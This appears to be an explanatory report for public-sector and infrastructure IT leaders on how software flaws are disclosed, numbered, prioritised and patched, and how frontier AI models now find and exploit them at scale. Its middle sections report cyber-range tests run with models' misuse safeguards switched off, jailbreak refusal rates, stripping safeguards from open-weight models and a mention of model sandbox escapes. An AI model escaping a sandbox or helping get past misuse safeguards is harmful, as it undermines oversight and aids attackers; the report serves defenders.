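# What government and critical-infrastructure IT leaders can do about software flaws found by AI

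## How a software flaw gets fixed, and who is responsible for each step

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program or its configuration that lets someone do something they shouldn't be able to, such as read other people's records or take over the computer. Governments, hospitals, utilities and transport networks run mostly on software that others wrote, so they inherit its flaws. Vulnerability management is the work of learning about these flaws, deciding which ones matter, and removing them before an intruder can use them. The work is roughly divided among the people who find flaws, the companies or open-source volunteers who repair them, and the organisations that run the software and install the repairs.

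AI has put that arrangement under strain, most visibly through the number of flaws. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports more than 67,000 newly catalogued flaws by mid-September 2026 and gives a forecast of 96,000 for the full year. Each flaw still has to go through much the same steps, which one invented case can illustrate.

Suppose a company sells a web component, Docslot, that lets visitors upload documents to a website. A city uses it on its building-permit site, and a federal civilian agency uses it on a benefits site that a contractor operates. A hospital has it without having bought it directly, because another company built Docslot into the hospital's patient portal. Docslot has a flaw that none of the three organisations knows about. A visitor can make the web server run an uploaded file as a program by giving the file a certain kind of name.

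### Discovery and the private report

A university researcher, a security firm, or a customer might find the flaw, sometimes by using an AI model to search for it. *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the standard names for the people involved: the finder, the reporter who tells the vendor, the vendor who made the product, the coordinator who helps them work together, and the deployer who has to install the fix. One person or organization can hold several roles. For example, a cloud provider is often both vendor and deployer. In an open-source project, a maintainer, the person or small team that looks after the code, takes the vendor's role.

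Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability depends partly on convention. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, by reading data, altering it or stopping the service. Insecure default settings usually qualify, but flooding a site with traffic usually does not. A product also does not usually qualify just because its vendor has stopped supporting it, so organizations that manage risk from a list of published flaws can overlook an unsupported system for years.

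The finder now writes an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of the flaw. Here it is a harmless file that shows the flaw can be exploited. Docslot's flaw is at this stage a zero-day, meaning that somebody knows about it and no fix exists, whether or not an attack has happened.

The finder of a flaw can compel others to do very little, but can report it to the vendor, publish it, or keep quiet. The usual course is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the finder reports the flaw privately and the details are published once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. The period of secrecy before publication is called the embargo. CERT/CC has coordinated such disclosures since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

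In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published advice for vendors on how to receive these reports. The guide, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), recommends a public policy with a clear reporting channel, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith, and a reply within a set time, such as two or three business days. US federal civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy, and EU law requires suppliers operating in the EU to have one.

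The joint guide leaves the length of an embargo to negotiation but cautions against long ones, because attackers may find the same flaw independently and each additional participant could leak it. The finder cannot force the vendor to write a patch, but the vendor generally cannot stop the finder from publishing, and that prospect gives the finder leverage. If Docslot's vendor does not answer, the finder can go to a coordinator, such as CERT/CC or CISA, which can press the vendor and bring in other affected companies but cannot fix the product.

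Meanwhile the city, the hospital and the agency can do nothing about Docslot in particular, but they may still have some protection. In *Mythos AI*, an article from the Center for Internet Security, Tony Sager argues that sensible configuration, networks divided into separate zones and layered defences will stop most realistic attack paths even before a patch exists. The centre is not neutral, since it publishes security standards built on these measures, but it is clear how they help. An intruder who takes over the permit server gains much less if that server cannot reach the payroll system.

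### The fix, the number and the public advisory

The vendor's engineers first reproduce the problem, then rank it against other reports. CISA and its partners advise them not to assume that customers have hardened their systems, to look for other examples of the same kind of mistake, and to send the repair back to the finder for checking. The finished repair is a patch, a software update that removes the flaw. If the patch will take weeks, the vendor may first publish a workaround, such as a setting that turns off uploads.

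Vulnerability disclosure has so far rested mainly on voluntary sharing, according to *Get Ready*, a client briefing from the law firm Skadden (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026). The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has begun to change that. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance. A final report is due no later than 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. The reporting duty sets no deadline for the fix itself, because the final report is due only once a fix exists. Werry and colleagues still expect the duty to add pressure on companies to repair exploited flaws, which seems right. The Act's full product requirements apply from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's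 *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page.

Next, the flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public serial number that lets everyone refer to it by the same name. CISA sponsors the CVE Program, and the MITRE Corporation serves as its secretariat. Vendors, researchers, national response teams and other authorised organisations assign the numbers, each for a defined range of products. The organisation with the closest responsibility for the product, often the vendor, gets the first chance to assign one. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body in the programme must decide whether the flaw is real and, if so, have another organisation assign the number within a further 72 hours.

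Some details of the CVE Program's rules matter a good deal to the people who later search for these numbers:

- Issuers should assign a number whether or not a fix exists. A CVE identifier is no evidence of a patch.
- Products that share the same vulnerable code share one number. The portal company's advisory should therefore cite Docslot's identifier, and a hospital that searches only for the name of its portal may find nothing. It needs a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components inside the product, to know that Docslot is there.
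- Software that was never publicly available should not get a number, so flaws in code the city wrote for its own use will normally have none.

The record usually carries a severity score from 0 to 10, set using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage that could cause. The published score usually doesn't account for where the software runs. The Docslot flaw might score 9.8 both on the city's public website and on a hospital test machine with no network connection.

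CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, set up in 2021, lists flaws that attackers have used or tried to use. Under CISA's June 2026 directive, *BOD 26-04*, a flaw's presence in the catalog is now one of the factors that determine how fast federal agencies must patch it.

Then the vendor publishes an advisory naming the affected versions, the fixed version and the steps to take. The joint guide recommends advisories that anyone can read without logging in and that software can also process. It discourages silent fixes, which vendors leave out of the release notes, and quotes CERT/CC's judgement that customers are far less likely to install them widely. Attackers also read advisories. With a patch available, Docslot's flaw is no longer a zero-day, but it is still present on every unpatched server.

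### Testing, installation and verification

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* includes a table of what each role does in each phase. The deployer has almost nothing to do until late in the process. It ranks fixes for installation and receives the advisory. In the last phase, deployment, the deployer is the only role with a task.

The city has the simplest job. Its staff install the patch on a copy of the permit site, check that residents can still upload drawings, and schedule the change for the live site. The hospital must wait for a second vendor, the portal company, to put the fixed version of Docslot into its own product and release it. Until then, the hospital can switch off uploads or place a filter in front of the portal. The filter is a compensating control, which is a protection that lowers the risk while the flaw remains.

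Suppose the hospital's ventilation controller also has a web page that uses Docslot. The controller is operational technology (OT), meaning computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, switchgear and trains. Restarting it at the wrong moment could disturb the air supply to an operating theatre, so engineers may reasonably cut it off from other networks first and patch it at the next planned shutdown.

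When a contractor carries out a fix for a federal agency, the agency remains responsible. The U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* makes the head of an agency responsible for protecting both the systems the agency runs and those a contractor runs on its behalf.

After a patch is installed, someone has to confirm that every server, including any that were forgotten, is running the new version and that the service still works. Someone also has to check whether an intruder got in before the patch, because patching does not remove an intruder who is already inside. CISA's June 2026 notice of the directive lists this check for intruders as a requirement for federal agencies in designated cases (CISA, 2026). Federal law also requires agencies to plan, carry out, evaluate and document remedial action, and to test their security controls at least once a year. That yearly test is only the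 legal minimum and is far too infrequent to verify the fix for a flaw on a public website.

Remediation, in the strict sense, means that the exposure has ended. A patch is the usual way to end it, but disabling, replacing or disconnecting the system also counts.

### Who answers for what inside an organisation

The federal government assigns these responsibilities most explicitly. In 1980, Congress required each agency to name a senior official for information management, a post that later became the chief information officer (CIO), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chief Information Officers (CIOs)* (2024). The agency head has overall responsibility and delegates to the CIO the authority to make the agency comply. The CIO designates a senior information security officer, whom most organisations call the chief information security officer (CISO). This officer must have security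 as a primary duty and lead an office with the resources for it.

The statute also makes senior officials secure the systems that support the operations they control. In everyday terms, these officials are the system owners, the people who run the benefits programme or the permit office. For Docslot, the CISO's office would spot the advisory and judge its urgency, while the system owner would know that the benefits site cannot go down on the last day of enrolment. If they disagree, the CIO has the statutory authority to decide.

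Cities and hospitals often use the same titles, but this statute does not apply to them. A hospital CISO's authority varies by hospital, and in a small city one person may hold every role described in this section.

### Whose orders reach whom

A national cyber agency, such as CISA or the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, mostly warns, advises and coordinates, though CISA can also give orders, within limits. The U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary* lets the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes CISA, issue binding operational directives (BODs) that carry out the security policies of the White House budget office. If there is a substantial threat to a federal agency's information security, the Secretary can issue an emergency directive, which can cover systems that others operate for the agency.

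Neither kind of order applies to national security systems, which include intelligence, military command, cryptologic and weapons systems, and systems that must stay classified. A payroll system does not count as one merely because a military mission depends on it. Other Defense Department and intelligence systems are also exempt if a breach would debilitate the mission.

CISA's binding directive on security updates does not apply to states, cities or private operators. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," CISA's Chris Butera told reporters in June 2026, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. CISA urged everyone else to adopt the same practices voluntarily.

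The law firm Wiley Rein's alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) explains that the June directive does not apply to contractors, although CISA told agencies to review their contracts to make sure contractors' work allows the agencies to comply. A sector regulator, which supervises one industry under its own laws, may also have authority over a private operator. US hospitals, for instance, answer to the Department of Health and Human Services for the security of patient records. Such rules tend to require a sound security process and seldom name a particular patch.

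| Organisation | Who can require it to act on the Docslot flaw |
|---|---|
| Federal civilian agency | CISA, by directive; the agency's own head and CIO |
| Contractor running the benefits site | The agency, through the contract |
| Military unit with Docslot on a national security system | Its own chain of command, not CISA |
| City | Its own leadership, and the state where state law provides for it |
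| Hospital | Its own management; the health regulator, within its rules |
| Docslot's vendor | Customers, so far as their contracts allow; EU authorities, for products sold there |

No one in the right-hand column could have ensured that a friendly researcher found the flaw before a criminal did. None of them could have made the vendor finish the patch on a given day, though a customer who had negotiated a repair time in advance is a partial exception. But the city's CIO could have known beforehand which servers ran Docslot, decided to patch the permit site before the parks calendar, and kept a test copy and a maintenance window ready. The CIO could also have written repair times and component lists into the next contract and asked the council for the money to do all this. Sager calls this kind of control over one's own systems a "home-field" advantage. Officials have it over their inventory,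 priorities, installation, contracts and budget.

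## What frontier AI has changed: more flaws, found sooner and exploited faster

Many software flaws used to stay hidden for years because few people had the skill to find them. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It was a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic held it back from general release because its safeguards against misuse were not yet good enough. Through Project Glasswing, the company instead gave access to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could search their own code first.

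### From finding to patch in Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes some of the early finds. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the affected line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Maintainers had patched all of these flaws by the day of the announcement.

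According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic worried about the model's ability to find flaws, but worried most about its ability to turn them into working attack steps and then join those steps into a complete attack.

Anthropic published the first results on 22 May in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders can't check the figure of ten thousand because Anthropic withholds details until the fixes are widely installed.

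Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by May. The model lists candidate flaws, and one of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each one, judges its severity and writes a report for the project's maintainers. By then the firms, with a little help from Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 candidates that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

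Anthropic keeps a running count on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded its figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November:

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with reports | 281 | 680 |
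| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Some of the gap is due to timing, since maintainers by convention have 90 days before the details are published. Anthropic also thinks it misses some fixes that projects release without an advisory. But several maintainers told the company that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. This dashboard also counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, whether or not users such as hospitals have installed it.

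Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a security company that sells data on exploited flaws, is the most persistent critic of these figures. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. His November follow-up, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), reports that Anthropic's ledger of individual findings marks 217 as fixed, while the dashboard shows 629, a mismatch similar to one he had noticed in September. By either count, most of the reported flaws remain open.

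Garrity also doubts how many of the findings are real. Anthropic now puts the share at 94.2%. The maintainers of curl, a tool that a huge number of programs use to transfer data, had ruled on 25 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service. They accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and rejected 19. The two success rates measure different things, because the outside firms count a bug as real even if the project doesn't try to defend against it or somebody has already reported it, while the scanning service leaves the checking to the maintainers. Curl's standard is more useful for somebody who has to decide what to fix.

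In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do and calls the data "fishy". He has a point about the missing details. But the case that AI can find many serious flaws doesn't depend on Anthropic's word, because a government laboratory has tested these models too.

### Tests by the AI Security Institute and others

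The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models. Some of its cyber tests are single tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in one program. Others use a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model must break into and take over step by step.

No model could complete AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to the summary in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 and also completed AISI's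 other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, it calculated that the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. The margin is unknown because only six of the test tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

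These early ranges were easy to attack because they had planted weaknesses and no security staff or alarms. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy follows many of the usual rules for a well-defended network and has no planted way in.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5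 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had not previously seen models form hypotheses, test them, and build or repair their own tools in its ranges.

Several things made the task easier than a real break-in. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. No defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A good security team might well have noticed an intruder that spent fifteen hours trying things. But $168 is very little money, and an attacker who fails against one organisation can try the next.

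The testing company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of easy challenges, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of hard ones, against 17% (Irregular, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, is better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). AISI's post of 1 December covers only OpenAI's models, though the institute expected to test other companies' models later.

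### What defenders have seen so far

The number of published flaws has risen steeply. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new CVE identifiers from January to early November 2026, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. In September, O'Flaherty reported a forecast of 96,000 for the full year, and VulnCheck's count had nearly reached that with seven weeks left. If O'Flaherty's count and VulnCheck's are comparable, the pace rose from about 1,800 a week before mid-September to about 3,300 a week afterward.

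It is hard to tell how much of the rise is due to AI, because a CVE record doesn't have to include how the flaw was found. Garrity could trace only 442 of the year's identifiers, roughly 0.5%, to Anthropic. Project Glasswing's open-source work therefore directly explains very little of the increase, though its partners and many other people now also use AI to search for flaws.

Vendors' patch releases have grown too. By May, Palo Alto Networks had issued one with over five times its usual number of patches, and Microsoft expected its own batches to "continue trending larger for some time". Microsoft's July release contained more than 600 fixes.

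Organisations were already falling behind on fixing software flaws before AI sped up their discovery and exploitation. Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches ranks exploiting these flaws as the most common way attackers get in. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations in the study fully fixed only 26% of the exploited flaws in CISA's KEV catalog, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43.

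Volume is part of the explanation. The median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to patch, up from 11, according to CISO Platform, and even strong security programmes left 60% to 70% of individual cases open after a week. For flaws of every kind, the number of cases on organisations' systems rose 78%, from 296 million to 527 million, while the number that organisations fixed proactively rose about 30%, to 63.7 million, according to Verizon totals given in Security Point Break (2026).

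AI flaw-finding did not cause this. Verizon's data run from November 2024 to October 2025, according to CPO Magazine, and end about five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes the problem to slow and sometimes incomplete patching of known flaws. The figures are best read as a baseline, showing that defenders had no spare capacity when the extra flaws began to arrive.

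Attackers had also been speeding up on their own. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, put the average time between a patch's release and the first exploitation of the flaw it fixed at 63 days in 2018 and 2019, and at five days in 2023. Attackers can compare the code before and after a patch to see what the vendor fixed. Turning that knowledge into a working exploit used to take skill and patience, but Cheng and colleagues found Mythos Preview very good at it. AI will probably shorten the interval further. This is an inference from how models perform in tests, which don't show how many real attackers use AI this way.

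Attackers still use only a small share of published flaws. Recorded Future, a company that tracks threats, listed 70 that attackers exploited or had ready-made tools for in August 2026, while about 9,000 new CVE identifiers were appearing in an average month, by VulnCheck's count. Recorded Future had counted 161 exploited flaws in the first half of 2025, or about 27 a month. The August list may use a wider definition, so the apparent rise is weak evidence that attackers are exploiting more flaws.

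Attackers also don't need exotic flaws. CISA's Vulnerability Review of August 2026, which covered two years of data, found that 41.5% of known exploited vulnerabilities belonged to types of mistake that specialists had labelled "unforgivable" nearly two decades ago. *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes these mistakes as well understood, easy to detect and avoidable when the software is written. One example is command injection, in which a program passes a visitor's text to the operating system as an instruction. Attackers and defenders can both use AI models to find such mistakes cheaply.

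### A worked example of a growing backlog

Some simple arithmetic shows why a rise in findings can overwhelm a team that was coping before. Let λ (lambda) be the number of new findings a week, μ (mu) the number of repairs a week, and B₀ the backlog at the start. After t weeks the backlog is

B₀ + (λ − μ)t

as long as the rates stay constant and the backlog doesn't reach zero. A new finding that joins the back of the queue waits roughly the backlog divided by μ.

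In a hypothetical example, a city's IT department starts with 240 open findings and each week receives 40 more and repairs 40. Its backlog is stable, and a new finding waits six weeks, close to Verizon's median of 43 days. Then new findings triple to 120 a week.

| Illustrative case | New findings a week (λ) | Repairs a week (μ) | Backlog after 26 weeks | Wait for a new finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
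| Before | 40 | 40 | 240 | 6 weeks |
| Findings triple | 120 | 40 | 2,320 | 58 weeks |
| Findings triple, repairs double | 120 | 80 | 1,280 | 16 weeks |

Doubling the repair rate would be very hard for most IT departments, and the city's backlog would still grow by 40 flaws a week. The city would have to triple its repairs to hold the backlog steady.

Project Glasswing's open-source figures follow the same pattern. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week, and maintainers patched about 23. If Anthropic had stopped reporting flaws on 2 November, maintainers would have needed nearly four years at that pace to patch the remaining 4,458. That estimate is probably too high, since some fixes go uncounted and many of the reports were recent.

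The city is much better off if only a few findings are urgent. If 5% of its 120 weekly findings need action at once, a team that can make 40 repairs a week fixes those six within days and has 34 repairs left for everything else. The total backlog still reaches 2,320 after half a year, but nothing in it is urgent. If p is the urgent share, the urgent queue grows only when pλ is greater than μ, which for this city means when more than a third of findings are urgent.

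The outcome then depends on sorting the findings correctly. If the city's findings were labelled as Claude labelled its own, with 91.5% high or critical, and the city treated all of those as urgent, it would have about 110 urgent findings a week and the urgent queue would grow by 70 a week. At the maintainers' 51.3%, the queue would still grow by about 22 a week. An operator's real share should be far lower, partly because Anthropic reports the flaws that look most serious first. Even so, the comparison shows that a team relying on severity labels can use up its whole capacity without making anybody safer.

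One software update often closes many flaws, so Microsoft's 600 fixes did not mean 600 separate jobs for each customer. But the share of flaws that need urgent fixes could grow. Organisations leave many flaws alone because nobody has bothered to write an exploit for them. If AI makes exploits easier to write, some of those flaws will become urgent.

### Do attackers or defenders gain?

In its May update, Anthropic makes the case for both answers. It warns of a dangerous interim period in which people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly. It also argues that Project Glasswing gives the most important defenders an "asymmetric advantage", because they can search their code before attackers have a comparable model.

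Pessimists argue that defenders have more work to do than attackers. An attacker needs only one usable flaw and does not care if the attack crashes the server, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, write a repair that breaks nothing else, and install it on every machine. So far, AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the other steps. The numbers above mostly support this argument, at least for open-source projects that rely on volunteers.

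Optimists answer that defenders can see their own source code, search it before release, and only have to fix each flaw once. Mozilla's 271 repairs are an example. Anthropic also reports that customers of its scanning tool, Claude Security, used a generally available model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. These customers were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for a volunteer maintainer. If every vendor worked like this, there would eventually be fewer flaws left to find.

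Both sides could be right about different periods. The main question is whether defenders can take advantage of their head start before it ends.

Mythos Preview had only a very short head start over rival companies' models. GPT-5.5 arrived in the same month, and The Decoder reports that it scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. (AISI's earlier figure for Mythos Preview was 73%.) Companies can at least restrict who uses such models and for what. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, which leaves about one in twelve that it doesn't refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%.

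Open-weight models are a harder problem because anyone can download them, run them privately and strip out their safeguards, and the developer can't take them back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best of these trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. A long run on a cyber range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which got about as far.

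Some of that time has now passed. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a Chinese model whose weights were released in November had matched a model Anthropic released in June on three new cyber ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

Software companies by convention get 90 days to fix a flaw before the details are published, and Verizon's median time for installing a fix is 43 days. Together that is 133 days, or a little over four months, compared with that delay of about five months. If everything goes at the usual speed, a flaw that a defender finds on the first day of the delay can be gone before open-weight models catch up, but one that sits for three months in a queue of candidates probably won't be. Most of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates had not reached a maintainer by November.

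A cyber range measures general skill, not whether a cheaper model would find the same flaws. A more direct clue comes from Anthropic's own ledger, where Garrity counted two findings marked as duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. He takes this as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws first, though some duplicates may be repeats within Anthropic's own scans. But he had also found 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them, which is hard to explain unless someone else found them first. If friendly researchers are finding the same flaws independently, attackers can too.

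The record of attacks is more reassuring. Of the 442 published flaws that Garrity traces to Anthropic, VulnCheck knows of two that attackers have exploited. If criminals were widely using AI-found flaws, more should have appeared after seven months. Garrity concludes that the talk of danger "isn't adding up", but his numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. These are mostly flaws that somebody reported privately and a maintainer then fixed, so they are the ones attackers had the least chance to use. The count also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed and flaws that attackers found with their own models and kept secret.

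On this evidence, early access has helped the organisations that write their own software and can release updates quickly. In October Anthropic opened its most capable models to more security professionals, in three tiers, which should widen the group. Cities, hospitals and utilities mostly aren't in that group. If Docslot's vendor had used such a model to find the flaw first, the hospital would still have had to wait for the portal company's update, and meanwhile the vendor's published patch would have shown attackers where to look.

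## Deciding which flaws to fix first

An organisation that can't install every fix at once needs a rule for what goes first. For years the usual rule was to sort by CVSS severity score, where by convention 7.0 and above is high and 9.0 and above is critical. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's count of new CVE identifiers had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Abdullahi argues that security teams also need to know whether attackers are using a flaw, whether attackers can reach it, and what harm it would do to the business.

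### Why a severity score makes a poor queue

The published score ignores both where the software runs and whether anyone is attacking the flaw. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that created the KEV catalog, explains why the agency stopped relying on the score. Attackers had publicly exploited fewer than 4% of all recorded flaws. Many flaws with a critical score are complicated to exploit, need special conditions, and have been exploited only in a laboratory. Meanwhile, some of the most damaging attacks combined several flaws with high, medium or even low scores, using a minor one to get in and another to gain more control.

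Sorting flaws by score can therefore put one that has been exploited only in a lab far above one that criminals use every day. It also leaves many flaws tied, as happened when Claude rated its own findings.

### The four questions in BOD 26-04

CISA's directive of 10 June 2026, BOD 26-04, sets deadlines by four questions and doesn't use the score at all. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* gives the definitions:

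- **Is the system publicly exposed?** It is if strangers can reach it over a public network such as the internet, wherever the machine physically sits. A staff login page on the open internet counts, even though strangers have no password. A cloud server that accepts connections only from the agency's own network doesn't.
- **Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?**
- **Can attackers automate the exploit?** They must be able to automate four steps reliably: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and triggering the flaw. A flaw that works only after somebody talks a particular employee into opening a file would usually not qualify.
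- **Does the attacker gain partial or total control?** Total means full control of the software that contains the flaw, or access to all the information on the system.

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every CVE identifier, through services such as a public data feed called Vulnrichment. The agency has to answer the exposure question itself, because only the agency knows where it runs the software. The answers combine into sixteen cases:

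| | Automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Not automatable, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, exposed | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check | 14 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 3 days and check | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, not exposed | 60 days | 60 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

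"Check" means that the agency must also examine the system for signs of an intruder, which CISA calls forensic triage. "Next upgrade" means that the fix can wait for the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild.

A flaw that meets three of the four conditions is enough to trigger the three-day deadline, CISA's Chris Butera told reporters, according to AFCEA, though early accounts of the directive tended to use an example that meets all four. Every flaw in the KEV catalog must be fixed within 14 days, even on a machine that no outsider can reach. The check applies to catalogued flaws that give an attacker total control and are also either exposed or automatable.

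The deadlines are in calendar days, according to InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04*, so a three-day deadline that starts on a Friday ends on Monday. A deadline can also change when the answers change. Taking a system off the internet can lengthen it, and a new KEV listing can shorten it overnight.

Two systems that use Docslot, the invented upload component, have the same score but different deadlines because their exposure differs. If attackers can automate the exploit and gain total control, the deadline is three days for the public benefits site and 60 days for an isolated test machine.

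### Tagging, attestation and the check for intruders

An agency can't judge whether a server is exposed if it doesn't know the server exists. The directive therefore requires agencies to keep finding and tagging every asset that outsiders can reach, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Agencies must also let CISA's Cyber Hygiene service scan them from outside, and attest every quarter to the internet addresses and domain names they expose. These scans can't find flaws that can only be reached with a password or from the internal network.

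CISA's implementation guidance suggests a schedule for the check, counted from the moment a flaw enters the KEV catalog. Inside Privacy summarises it:

1. Within 2 hours, the agency works out whether the flaw needs the check, calls in its response team, and sets up communications that an intruder on the network couldn't read.
2. Between 2 and 24 hours, it copies evidence that would vanish when the machine loses power, such as the contents of memory, and then installs the patch.
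3. Between 6 and 24 hours, it begins to contain the affected systems, taking care not to destroy evidence or alert the intruder.
4. Between 24 and 48 hours, it searches the evidence for unauthorised access, movement to other machines, hidden ways back in and stolen data.
5. Between 48 and 72 hours, it writes a report with a timeline, findings and next steps.

The check is mandatory in the designated cases, while the hourly schedule is recommended practice. Checking before patching matters because installing a patch often means restarting the machine, which erases memory that might have shown an intruder at work. An IT team that patches first, as most would by instinct, may never find out whether an intruder had already got in.

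Small agencies rarely employ people who can do this kind of analysis. AFCEA reports Butera's offer that CISA can help with it.

According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, the directive required agencies to update their policies for KEV flaws immediately and their processes for other flaws within 60 days, and to meet the new patching deadlines within 180 days. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use, gives the last two deadlines as 7 August and 7 December 2026.

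### What the directive replaced

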